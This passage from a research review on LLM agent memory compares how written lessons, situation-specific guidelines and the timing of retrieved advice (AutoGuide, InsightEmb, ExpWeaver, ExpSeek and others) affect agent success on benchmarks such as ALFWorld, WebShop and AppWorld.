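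| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 46.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT Decisions | 20.8 | 32.1 |
| JEV | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Decider v1.2 | 89.7 | 85.3 |

The sixth model, GPT-6 Luna, barely changed. Decider v1.2 did well without any help, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally.

The experiment with the shorter goal shows that the models can find their way to a microwave when heating is all they have to do, but it doesn't show that they could identify heating as the necessary first step when given the full goal. The reminder was meant to supply that point. Its failure could mean that the models couldn't work out which requirements it referred to, or that they did and still chose the easier step.

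### Correct facts, wrong action

Li and colleagues tested understanding a situation separately from choosing an action. They gave 17 fast systems (including JEV) and the reasoning model GPT-6.1 a set of 19,663 situations from household tasks, text games, customer service, web navigation and programming. For each situation, they asked which action to take and also asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying.

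For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. The questions may have left out something important, so this doesn't prove that the models knew enough. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 more situations in which the facts were certain to be sufficient. Each came with four numbered rules and an instruction to apply the first whose condition held, or to take a default action if none did.

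JEV answered the factual questions almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given only a list of the facts, but only 79.1% of the time when given the history in which those facts appeared. Adding a summary of the relevant facts to the history raised this to 97.4%, and adding irrelevant facts lowered it to 75.1%. Of its 251 errors, 125 came from applying a later rule and skipping an earlier one that also applied. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

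These rules were much more precise than most insights. Each paired a condition with an action, and JEV could identify every fact it needed. It still chose wrongly in a fifth of cases, because it had to collect the facts from a long text and apply the rules at the same time. When a short program applied the rules to JEV's answers, it chose correctly 99.6% of the time. Some models didn't need the program. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone.

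ALFWorld has no such list of rules, so the agent also has to decide what to aim for next. Li and colleagues added different kinds of correct information to the prompt in 644 ALFWorld situations. One kind was facts, including where the agent had seen the objects it needed and which places it had not yet visited. Another was the next subgoal, a short statement telling the agent, for example, to fetch an object or go to an appliance. The first row of the table shows accuracy in per cent, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

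| Information added | JEV | Clef | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.6 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 95.3 |
| Facts | +5.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Next subgoal | +16.3 | +5.9 | +6.4 | +0.9 |
| Facts and next subgoal | +21.3 | +5.1 | +8.7 | +1.9 |

Giving JEV the next subgoal helped three times as much as giving it the facts. A general insight leaves out the next subgoal because it depends on how far the agent has got, so someone has to supply it. JEV's own choice of subgoal was right in only 66.8% of situations, and adding its own facts and subgoals to the prompt raised its accuracy by just 6.4 points.

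More information could also do harm. When the agent had seen one object it needed but not another, the added facts lowered Gemma's accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%. The list of unvisited places led it to keep searching when it should have fetched the object it had already found. Zhao, Wang and colleagues saw a similar distraction with written lessons, but here every added statement was correct and about the current task.

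GPT-6.1 had little to gain from any of this, because it already chose correctly 95.3% of the time. Part of its remaining error comes from the scoring. In some ALFWorld situations in the main benchmark, GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly but chose an action that was scored as wrong. In 34% of these cases, its action was as good as the official answer. Li and colleagues tested single choices on recorded histories, so their figures don't show how many whole tasks would fail because of these errors.

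### Does writing out the reasoning close the gap?

Researchers had already described a "knowing-doing gap" in models that reason in words before they choose, which JEV and the other fast systems don't do. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma2 27B on a game in which the player repeatedly presses one of several buttons to collect as much reward as possible. A standard algorithm for this game scores each button by combining its average reward so far with a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores, and press the highest-scoring button.

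The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) rather than the one its calculations favoured (21%). The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%. When the system made the model try every button first, it performed almost as well as the algorithm. The model could therefore use information about the buttons once it had it, but did not act on its own conclusion that it should gather more.

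Newer reasoning models can do much better on simple choices. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures how often a model recognises that it needs an external tool but doesn't call it, then subtracts how often it calls a tool without recognising a need for one. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first.

Research on games suggests that models often fail to use the information they have when choosing an action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that information about the hidden state of a game was still present in the layers where the model formed its action, but the model made poor use of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about some failures in text-based grid worlds, although its measurements can't identify the cause of any particular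 failure.

On longer tasks, strong models can identify a problem correctly and still handle it badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put four models in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier could arise, and each week the model had to write down what it thought was happening before placing an order. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the problems, typically within a week.

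Their results still differed widely. On a scale where 0 is the cost of a simple reordering rule that ignores warning signs and 1 is the cost of a policy that calculates the probabilities exactly, the four models scored from 0.62 down to −0.23. Two of them did worse than the simple rule, although they named the problems slightly faster than the other two. They also ran out of stock less often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, and Deb and Krishnan's reading of their records suggests that they paid too much for protection. The lesson "The port is congested, so act early" would have been true but wouldn't have helped them, because they needed to know how many units to order and by which route.

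In a poker experiment in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they would need to justify a bet, the rule for comparing the two, and their decision. They almost always carried out the decision they had written. The errors arose earlier, when the agents drew a conclusion from their own rule. In a separate test with the same kind of explicit decision line, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its written decision only 0.7% of the time.

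In one hand, Claude estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the required chance at 16.7%. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised the bet because the difference was more than 5 points. Instead it only matched the bet, citing its hand's "marginal strength". Mistakes of this kind made up a third of Claude's errors that Wang could interpret, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. They made up only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length.

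Wang then told Claude to apply the rule mechanically and raise whenever the difference was large enough, even when the hand looked weak. The share of decisions that contradicted the agent's own rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. Unlike the reminder about dependencies, this instruction specified the situation, the action and the excuse the agent was likely to make.

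## Do lessons work better when they name the situation they apply to?

A conditional guideline is a lesson that names a situation and the action to take in it. An invented example is "When you are holding a dirty knife and are not at a sink, go to the sink." An agent that reads this only in that situation has little left to work out. *AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes such guidelines from past attempts and shows each one only when its situation comes up.

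### How AutoGuide writes and selects guidelines

AutoGuide learns from contrastive pairs, as ExpeL does, but it concentrates on the point where the two attempts part. For each pair, it takes five steps:

1. Find the first step at which the two attempts take different actions.
2. Ask a model to summarise the situation just before that step in a general phrase.
3. Compare the phrase with the situations already in memory, and reuse the old wording if one of them matches.
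4. Ask a model to compare the two attempts and write a guideline for that situation.
5. Store the guideline under the description of the situation.

One pair of attempts comes from WebArena's copy of the forum site Reddit. The two attempts diverge at the first action, so the description of the situation is "On the Reddit main page". The guideline for reaching a particular forum is to click the link "Forums", just above "Wiki".

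On a new task, AutoGuide goes through a similar routine before every action. A model summarises the current situation, and the system fetches the guidelines stored under a matching description. If there are more than a set number k, usually two, a model picks the k most useful for the next action. The agent then chooses its action:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, cₜ, ℓₜ)

Here cₜ is the summary of the situation and ℓₜ is the set of selected guidelines. Unlike ExpeL's list, ℓₜ changes from step to step, and it is empty when no description matches.

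Fu and colleagues print four guidelines for the Reddit main page, which cover editing a profile, opening a forum, creating one, and liking a user's posts. Clicking "Forums" is correct whenever the agent is on that page and wants to reach a forum, but the stored description specifies only the page, so the selection model or the agent still has to match the guideline to the task.

AutoGuide also keeps details that ExpeL's prompt discourages. On WebArena, its guidelines must leave out user and forum names but include the exact labels of links and buttons, which stay the same from task to task. In ALFWorld, where the rooms differ between tasks, the descriptions of situations leave out objects and places, as in "Looking for an object, but it's not here." Some of the ALFWorld guidelines may be hardly more concrete than ExpeL's insights, and differ mainly in when the agent sees them.

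In one household task, the ReAct agent took the wrong item. Fu and colleagues saw ReAct agents confuse objects with similar names, such as a soap bottle and a soap bar. The ExpeL agent focused on an insight about specifying an item's number and location, which didn't apply to its situation, and acted incorrectly. The AutoGuide agent received only guidelines for its situation and completed the task.

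### How much better were the results?

Fu and colleagues compared AutoGuide with ReAct and with an agent that read ExpeL's insights. They used GPT-3.5-turbo models for ALFWorld and WebShop, and GPT-4-turbo for WebArena's Reddit tasks. The last three rows add Reflexion with up to three trials. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop | WebArena (Reddit) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
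| ReAct | 54.5 | 30 | 8.0 |
| ExpeL's insights | 59.0 | 35 | 21.8 |
| AutoGuide | 79.1 | 46 | 47.1 |
| ReAct and Reflexion | 67.2 | 51 | – |
| ExpeL's insights and Reflexion | 71.6 | 42 | – |
| AutoGuide and Reflexion | 88.1 | 57 | – |

AutoGuide completed 27 more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks than the agent with ExpeL's insights, and 22 more of the 87 Reddit tasks. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance. On WebShop, it completed 11 more of the 100 requests, a lead of about one and a half standard errors.

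On WebShop, an agent using Reflexion succeeded on 51% of requests, but only 42% when it also had ExpeL's insights. Fu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant insights conflicted with the reflections. The drop is only nine requests. But when the agent had a single attempt, the insights also lowered its average reward from 66.4 to 60.9, even though they raised its success rate. They may have helped it find a few perfect matches while making its other purchases worse.

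The result for Reflexion alone is also surprising because the method had failed on WebShop in 2023. Fu and colleagues had rewritten its prompt and used GPT-4-turbo to write the reflections.

### Was the comparison fair to ExpeL?

In this comparison, Fu and colleagues ran ExpeL without its retrieval of similar trajectories, which they regard as a separate technique that AutoGuide could also use. This isolates the effect of the written lessons, but it doesn't show that AutoGuide outperforms the full ExpeL system. In the original ExpeL experiments, retrieved trajectories helped more than insights on ALFWorld.

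The two sets of lessons also came from different experience. Fu and colleagues copied the ALFWorld and WebShop insights from the ExpeL paper, but AutoGuide's guidelines came from new attempts at 100 ALFWorld tasks and 50 WebShop requests. Some of AutoGuide's advantage may therefore come from better or more suitable attempts.

On WebArena, the AutoGuide paper tests its own version of ExpeL, built from the same 19 training tasks as AutoGuide, so that comparison is fairer. Each training task came with a human demonstration, which served as the successful attempt to compare with a failed one. The ReAct agent did not have these demonstrations, so the rise from ReAct's 8.0% to AutoGuide's 47.1% partly reflects what they showed about the site.

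AutoGuide's advantage was smaller in a later comparison. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested all three methods with GPT-4-Turbo as the agent. On ALFWorld, ReAct succeeded on 80.6% of tasks, ExpeL on 81.3% and AutoGuide on 83.6%, so AutoGuide led ExpeL by three tasks, down from 27 in the earlier comparison. On WebShop, the success rates were 37%, 42% and 47%, in the same order.

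Yang and colleagues describe ExpeL as retrieving both trajectories and insights, so their ExpeL agent was probably more complete. The stronger model also left less room for improvement, since it completed four-fifths of the ALFWorld tasks without lessons. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. Either way, the 20-point lead on ALFWorld doesn't carry over to every model.

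### What does the description of the situation add?

AutoGuide gives the agent a summary of its situation, a few guidelines, and the benefit of extra model calls. Fu and colleagues tested the parts separately on WebShop:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| ReAct | 30% |
| With a summary of the situation, no guidelines | 36% |
| With guidelines, no summary | 37% |
| With both | 46% |

The summary helped about as much as the guidelines did, although it contains no lesson from past attempts. Fu and colleagues think it makes the agent check where it is before it acts. ReasoningBank may help partly for the same reason.

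In the third version, a model wrote guidelines without situation descriptions, and GPT-3.5-turbo chose the relevant ones by reading the attempt so far. That agent also received different lessons at different steps. Adding the descriptions raised its success rate by nine points, which is the most direct evidence that naming the situation helps. However, the ablation used only 100 requests, so its result is suggestive at best.

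The number of guidelines mattered less. The success rate was 42% with one guideline per step, 46% with up to two, 47% with up to three and 43% with up to five. Fu and colleagues suggest that five guidelines can make the agent overthink, but chance could explain all the differences among these four settings.

The ReAct agent's success rate on WebShop rose from 30% with one example of a complete attempt to 38% with six examples, which nearly filled GPT-3.5-turbo's prompt. AutoGuide reached 46% with one example and two short guidelines per step.

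### Looking beyond the first difference

AutoGuide learns from the first difference between two attempts, even when that difference is harmless. Like ExpeL, it produces nothing for tasks without a successful attempt. *JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. One model picks out the critical steps in one or more attempts, successful or failed. Another model reads the pages at those steps and writes a hint, which the system stores with a description of the situation.

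When GPT-5 both chose the actions and wrote the hints, the hints raised its average score from 66.1% to 77.0% on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, but only from 71.5% to 73.9% on MiniWoB++, a set of small web exercises. A strong model can therefore still benefit from hints, perhaps because it can't predict how a company's software arranges its menus.

In one WorkArena task, an agent had to sort a list of hardware using hints written by a model. When the model wrote hints without first selecting critical steps, it advised the agent to personalise the list and then click the column headers or use a menu, and the agent succeeded 10% of the time. When the model selected critical steps first, it advised the agent to expand the filter panel, click "Add Sort", choose the fields and directions, and run the filter, and the same agent succeeded 70% of the time. Both hints name particular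 controls, so concrete wording alone can't explain the difference. Nekoei and colleagues chose this task as an illustration, and the average gains are much smaller.

They also rebuilt AutoGuide, for which they found no public code, and ran it with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. It outperformed ReAct on all their benchmarks, but by more with the weaker model. This fits AutoGuide's small lead with GPT-4-Turbo on ALFWorld.

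### Lessons for part of a task

A guideline can cover a subtask instead of a whole task or a single step. Many tasks share subtasks, such as logging in or reading through several pages of results. In the IBM report *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) compare tips written for whole tasks with tips written for subtasks.

Their system splits a trajectory into subtasks and gives each a general description, such as "Authenticate with Spotify". A model then writes two to four tips for each subtask. One login tip is to fetch the account's password from the user's stored credentials before trying to authenticate. The system removes names from the descriptions, groups similar subtasks from different apps, and merges tips that repeat or contradict one another, so a tip learned from a music app can help with a phone app. In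 the full format, a tip also has a trigger, such as "When task involves removing all items from cart", and sometimes a warning about what not to do.

Fang and colleagues tested the tips on new AppWorld tasks, where GPT-4.1 both wrote the tips and acted as the agent. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with about three variants of the same request, and a scenario counts as complete only if the agent solves every variant. The figures are percentages.

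| Tips | How the system chose them | Tasks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| Per task | Similar descriptions | 72.0 | 62.5 |
| Per subtask | Similar descriptions | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| Per subtask | A model's judgement | 73.2 | 64.3 |

These percentages come from 168 tasks in 56 scenarios. With the same method of choosing tips, the agent solved three more tasks with subtask tips than with task tips but completed three fewer scenarios, so neither kind has a clear advantage. Fang and colleagues suggest that a tip about a whole task encourages the agent to handle every variant the same way. The largest gain over no tips, eight scenarios, is only about one and a half standard errors.

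The choice of tips could also make the agent worse. When the system took tips only from the three most similar past tasks, with a loose similarity threshold, the success rate fell to 66.7%, and the agent completed five fewer tasks than it did with no tips.

This experiment doesn't fully test guidance for subtasks, because the agent received all its tips before it started. At the login screen, its prompt also included the tips for later subtasks. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a method that matches lessons to situations more closely. It labels each lesson with a phase of the work, such as analysis, and retrieves one at the start of each subtask.

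*Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (Luo, Beechey and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a phone from screenshots and looks up past experience at every step. Its memory groups similar screens. For each group, it records what earlier agents tried to do, how they went about it, and whether it worked. In one failed attempt, an agent looking for the Google Play Store in the notification settings kept scrolling through the list of apps.

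With an 8-billion-parameter model, the agent succeeded in 34.2% of attempts without memory, 38.5% with memories of single actions, 45.3% with memories of subgoals, and 36.8% with memories of whole tasks. When Luo and colleagues kept the subgoals but removed the links to shared screens, the rate fell to 30.8%, below the agent with no memory. This suggests that the link to the current screen matters as much as the size of the lesson, but the test had only 13 tasks, too few for a firm ranking.

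### Matching a lesson to the next obstacle

A lesson can be relevant to the task but come before the agent needs it. Suppose an agent has to put a hot potato in the fridge but hasn't found the potato yet. A search for insights with similar wording will probably return one about heating food, but the agent first needs advice about where to look.

Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InsightEmb*, trained a retrieval model to find the insight that addresses the next obstacle. At every step, it turns the current situation into a list of numbers and selects the insight I from the collection ℐ whose list is most similar:

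I* = argmax sim(f(sₜ), f(I)), taken over all I in ℐ

Here f turns a text into a list of numbers, sim measures how similar two such lists are, and sₜ includes the task, the recent actions and the latest observation. The insights can stay general because the retrieval model determines when each one applies, whereas AutoGuide writes that condition into each guideline.

The training data come entirely from mathematics problems. Chung and colleagues had a model write general rules from its solutions, then try problems with and without each rule. They trained f to place each rule close to the problems it helped solve and away from those it didn't. They reasoned that matching "at least one red ball" to the rule "count the cases with none" is like matching a household situation to the advice that resolves it. A second round of training brought together problems that need similar solutions.

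Unlike ReMe's success ratio, this method compares results with and without the rule. But each label is based on a single attempt, so some labels will be wrong by chance.

The next table shows results for a Qwen3-8B agent that received one item from the collection at each step, either a single rule or a bundle of several. WebShop figures are average scores, which include partial credit. The other figures are success rates in per cent.

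| Insights and retrieval | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.9 | 31.0 | 2.4 |
| Bundles, standard retrieval | 54.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Bundles, InsightEmb | 60.7 | 31.7 | 8.0 |
| Single rules, standard retrieval | 55.0 | 28.3 | 7.4 |
| Single rules, InsightEmb | 59.3 | 32.1 | 10.2 |

On WebShop, an agent with no insights scored 31.0 over 500 requests. Standard retrieval of insight bundles lowered the score to 18.4, a drop far too large to be due to chance. InsightEmb drew on the same bundles and scored 31.7, so it mainly prevented the harm that standard retrieval caused.

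In the WebShop comparison, both agents received the same kind of text, in the same place, from the same collection. Only the choice of bundle differed, and it changed the average score by 13 points. The content of a lesson can therefore matter a great deal when the agent reads one at a time, even though replacing ExpeL's whole list with symbols changed little.

The gains on ALFWorld are less certain, since InsightEmb led standard retrieval by 4 to 6 points and the percentages correspond to 140 tasks. A retrieval model that Chung and colleagues trained on ALFWorld itself reached 57.9% with either form of insight. The model trained on mathematics did slightly better, by at most four tasks.

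### Broad advice first, details when something goes wrong

Yang and colleagues combine lessons at several levels of detail. Before their agent gathers any experience, a model reads a description of the environment and a few examples, then writes up to ten points for the agent to concentrate on during its training tasks. Afterwards the model writes tips for each training task, mixing general principles with specific techniques. For a new task, the agent receives the trajectories and tips from the two most similar training tasks.

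The agent gets the most specific guidance only when an observation indicates a problem. A model then summarises the goal, the starting conditions and the progress so far, writes and answers questions about what has gone wrong, and proposes the next step. This guidance resembles a reflection, but the agent can use it in the same attempt.

With GPT-4-Turbo, the full system succeeded on 91% of ALFWorld tasks, 57% of WebShop requests and 74% of ScienceWorld tasks. ExpeL reached 81%, 42% and 57%. On ALFWorld, Yang and colleagues also added the parts to ReAct separately:

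| Version | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| ReAct | 80.6% |
| With initial focus points | 85.8% |
| With tips | 86.6% |
| With analysis of problems | 85.8% |
| With tips and analysis | 88.1% |
| With all three | 91.0% |

Each part alone helped the agent solve seven or eight more tasks out of 134. Because these gains are so similar, it is hard to credit them to any one level of detail. Focus points drawn from a description of the environment helped about as much as tips from training attempts, so some of the benefit may come from having the model think about the task in advance.

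Here too, more tips were not always better. Tips from two or three similar tasks gave a success rate of 86.6%, but tips from five gave 81.3%, almost the same as using no tips. Unlike AutoGuide, this system matches tips to the task rather than to the step, so using more of them probably adds more text that doesn't apply.

### Rules that can stop an action

The system in *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turns reflections on failed attempts into short rules and shows the agent the ones relevant to its current state. Because a lesson in the prompt can't rule out a wrong action, the system also tests each action the agent proposes against a set of permitted actions, C(sₜ). If the action isn't in the set, the agent has to choose again or fall back on a safe default.

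They collected rules over five rounds on 60 ALFWorld tasks and tested them on another 74, using Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Success rate on the 74 tasks |
|---|---:|
| Reflexion, six rounds on these tasks | 86.9% |
| Rules from the training tasks, one attempt | 87.8% |
| Rules and the action check | 91.4% |

The agent with rules matched Reflexion without retrying the test tasks, which suggests that lessons from failures can carry over to new ALFWorld tasks. It had reached 100% on the training tasks by the third round. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks share a regular structure and that rules may be harder to learn in more varied environments.

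The action check added the equivalent of about three tasks, too few to rule out chance. No experiment tested the check without the learned rules, and the permitted actions come from the environment or from rules that a user supplies. The extra gain might therefore have little to do with what the agent learned.

A check of this kind also catches only some mistakes. It could stop an agent from trying to clean a knife at a countertop, where the command has no effect. But putting an unwashed bowl in the fridge is a valid command, so it would pass unless a rule included the task's requirement for a clean bowl. Even when the check rejects a bad action, it doesn't identify the best of the remaining ones.

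### The price of precision

AutoGuide can need up to three extra model calls before each action: one to summarise the situation, one to match it to a stored description, and one to choose among the guidelines. A 20-step task could take 80 calls instead of 20. AutoGuide doesn't necessarily use more text than ExpeL, because the agent reads fewer lessons at a time. On ALFWorld, Yang and colleagues measured averages of about 4,800 tokens per step for AutoGuide, 5,100 for ExpeL and 1,700 for ReAct. AutoGuide also finished in slightly fewer steps than either.

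Nekoei and colleagues offer an option that uses less compute. The system retrieves a few hints at the start, and the agent picks a relevant one as it chooses each action. Other systems let the agent decide when to consult its lessons.

Precise guidelines also take preparation for each new environment. AutoGuide needed people to demonstrate tasks on each of three real websites, though only six tasks in all. With GPT-4V, a model that reads images, success rose from 2 to 19 of 30 tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, from 5 to 9 of 20 on Google Flights, and from 1 to 14 of 20 on the course site Coursera, where only one task had been demonstrated.

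A guideline that names a link stops working when the site renames that link, and it may not apply to other sites at all. The model writing the guidelines can also include such details by mistake. One of AutoGuide's published guidelines for forum pages locates a button below the heading "/f/books", the name of a single forum, although the prompt told the model to leave such names out.

Nekoei and colleagues tested how well hints transfer between tasks by withholding every hint that came from the task being attempted. On WorkArena, hints from other tasks in the same software still helped. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the differences between methods were within the noise. The team did not test transfer between benchmarks because the hints describe the structure of a particular interface.

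Fu and colleagues tried such a transfer from WebShop to WebArena's shopping site, which has different pages, actions and kinds of request. With the WebShop guidelines, successes rose from 10 of 98 tasks (10.2%) to 20 (20.4%). The gain is about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

However, GPT-4-Turbo first had to adapt the guidelines to what the agent sees on the new site. ExpeL's transfer from HotpotQA to fact-checking also depended on GPT-4 rewriting the insights. There was no comparison agent that received advice from GPT-4-Turbo without the WebShop guidelines, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the WebShop experience.

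General insights came closer to AutoGuide in this transfer test than in the main comparison. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 18.5% for ExpeL on these 98 tasks, about two tasks below AutoGuide. AutoGuide led by 22 tasks on WebArena's Reddit tasks, where it had prior experience with the site.

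## When during a task should a lesson be shown?

AutoGuide looks for a matching guideline before every action, whereas ExpeL puts its insights in the prompt at the start and leaves them there. The two systems also write different lessons, so comparing them can't show how much the timing matters. A cleaner test uses the same lessons and varies only the timing.

### Three policies

Let R be the system's method of choosing lessons, x the task description and hₜ the history up to step t. Researchers have mainly compared three policies:

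| Policy | Lessons the agent reads at step t |
|---|---|
| Once at the start | R(x), unchanged throughout the task |
| At every step | R(hₜ), chosen afresh each time |
| On request | R(hₜ) if the agent asks, otherwise nothing new |

For stored trajectories, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, call the first policy static and the second dynamic.

*SLEA-RL* (2026) argues for choosing lessons at every step. Twenty steps into a household task, the room and the objects in front of the agent have little to do with the original request, so lessons that matched the request may no longer help. Lessons chosen for the latest observation should be more useful for choosing the next action. This argument holds only if the system can find those lessons and reading the extra text does no harm.

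Extra text can do harm. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, gave GPT-5.4-mini the same list of lessons in different ways on 168 AppWorld tasks, in which the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The figures are averages over five runs.

| What the agent read | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| No lessons | 44.3% |
| Whole list, once at the start | 60.2% |
| Whole list, at every step | 51.5% |
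| Five lessons closest in meaning, at every step | 54.3% |
| Five lessons with the most similar words, at every step | 52.0% |
| Five random lessons, at every step | 51.7% |

The second and third rows use identical text, so the gap of nearly nine points, or about 15 tasks, comes from the timing. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Choosing five lessons to suit each step did no better than choosing them at random, as the difference was within the margin of error. Edy and colleagues suggest that the lesson an agent needs often doesn't resemble the step it is on, so a search for similar text misses it. When the search by similar words returned 30 lessons instead of five, the success rate rose to 58.2%, still slightly below the rate from showing the whole list at the start.

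### Letting the agent ask

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, tested the on-request policy with a method called ExpWeaver. They are largely the same team that ran the faithfulness study. ExpWeaver changes neither the lessons nor the way a system stores them. It only adds an instruction that the agent may consult past experience while it reasons. Each step then runs as follows:

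1. The agent writes its reasoning about the current situation.
2. If it wants help, it adds a special retrieval marker to that reasoning.
3. The system searches the memory, using the current context as the query, and adds what it finds to the prompt.
4. The agent chooses its action. Without the marker, it goes straight from reasoning to action.

In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy a black long-sleeved T-shirt for less than $25. It found one for $10.99, but the page offered a choice of sizes and the request didn't specify a size. The agent wrote that it wasn't sure whether it had to pick one and asked for help. It then received a lesson that would have been useless while it was still typing its search: select a value for every option before buying, and take any available value if the request names none. The agent chose black and small, and the purchase earned full marks.

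Zhao, Wang and colleagues added ExpWeaver to ReasoningBank, Agent Workflow Memory, G-Memory and SkillRL, a system that stores reusable skills. They tested seven models as agents, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, on ALFWorld, WebShop and several sets of factual questions. They report that showing lessons when the agent requested them beat the other policies in nearly all settings.

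The SkillRL comparison best isolates the effect of timing because its skill library stays fixed during testing. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons as it works, so an agent that does better early on may store better lessons for later, and its final score would then reflect the quality of those lessons as well as timing.

The effect grew after the team trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each completed task. The agent that could ask for lessons then scored 5.3 points higher than the agent that read them at the start, and 8.0 points higher than the one that read them at every step. All three did better than an agent trained without lessons. On ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, these leads amount to about seven and eleven tasks, so only the larger one is reasonably distinguishable from noise.

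### What if the lesson is empty?

If the agent asks for a lesson at the right moment, the lesson's content should matter. To test this, Zhao, Wang and colleagues let the agent ask as usual but returned nothing. In another condition, they gave the agent real lessons about as often as before, but at random steps. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model and memory | Environment | Requested lesson | Empty lesson | Random timing |
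|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | ALFWorld | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | WebShop | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, G-Memory | ALFWorld | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, G-Memory | WebShop | 45.6 | 39.5 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | ALFWorld | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | WebShop | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, G-Memory | ALFWorld | 88.8 | 85.8 | 81.3 |
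| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, G-Memory | WebShop | 66.0 | 64.1 | 62.1 |

In the first row, emptying the lessons lowered the score by only 1.8 points, or about two tasks, although the agent asked for help more than twice per task. This fits the earlier finding that ReasoningBank's lessons could be replaced with symbols with little loss. Perhaps the agent benefits from stopping to notice that it is stuck, much as AutoGuide's agent benefited from a summary of its situation. With G-Memory, the same model lost eight points on the same tasks. With DeepSeek, however, the loss was larger for ReasoningBank, so the difference may not be due to G-Memory's records of past attempts, which are more concrete than ReasoningBank's lessons.

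The number of requests is a reason to distrust some of these gaps. On WebShop with G-Memory, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.04 requests per task, so it asked for help in at most about 4% of tasks. Emptying the lessons in those tasks could lower the score by at most about 4 points, but the reported drop is 6. Some of that drop must have another cause, most likely the usual variation between runs, and a gap of 1.8 points is well within that variation.

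Still, the requested lesson did better than the empty one in all eight rows and in four other comparisons on HotpotQA. The lesson's content probably helps, but these experiments don't show how much.

The last column may be more informative. In ten of the twelve comparisons, real lessons shown at random moments did worse than empty lessons shown at moments the agent chose. So a lesson shown when the agent doesn't need it may be worse than no lesson. That would also explain why repeating the whole list at every step hurt GPT-5.4-mini.

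### When do agents ask?

On ALFWorld, agents asked for lessons mostly at the first step. They asked far less after that, though they occasionally did so later in the task, often when they couldn't find an object. An agent that asks only at the first step is in much the same position as one that reads its lessons at the start. Part of ExpWeaver's advantage may therefore come from tasks in which the agent never asks and so isn't distracted by lessons.

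In one example, the agent had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. It looked in two cabinets, wrote that it had checked every visible location, and asked for help. The memory returned a suggestion to try the fridge or the counter. The fridge contained no apple, so the agent asked again and received a suggestion to try the garbage can, where it found two apples. It heated one but put it on a plate in a cabinet, yet the printed record ends with the task solved. The example shows how a lesson can redirect a search, but it is poor evidence that the agent completed its task.

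Requests also tended to come when the model was uncertain. A model's uncertainty about its next token can be measured by the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers every possible token. Entropy is zero when the model is sure of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more alternatives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues averaged it over each piece of reasoning on ALFWorld and found that requests tended to fall at the peaks.

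### Using uncertainty as the trigger

A system can also measure this uncertainty and show a lesson without waiting for a request. *ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. A model first compares failed and successful attempts at 170 training questions. For each wrong step, it records what the agent did, why it was wrong, and how to correct it.

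The system then fits a curve that predicts from a step's entropy whether the step is wrong, and uses the curve to set a lower and an upper threshold. The agent gets no help below the lower threshold and always gets help above the upper one. Between them, the chance of help rises steadily. When the system intervenes, a separate model reads the history and the relevant records and writes guidance for that moment. The system never intervenes twice in a row.

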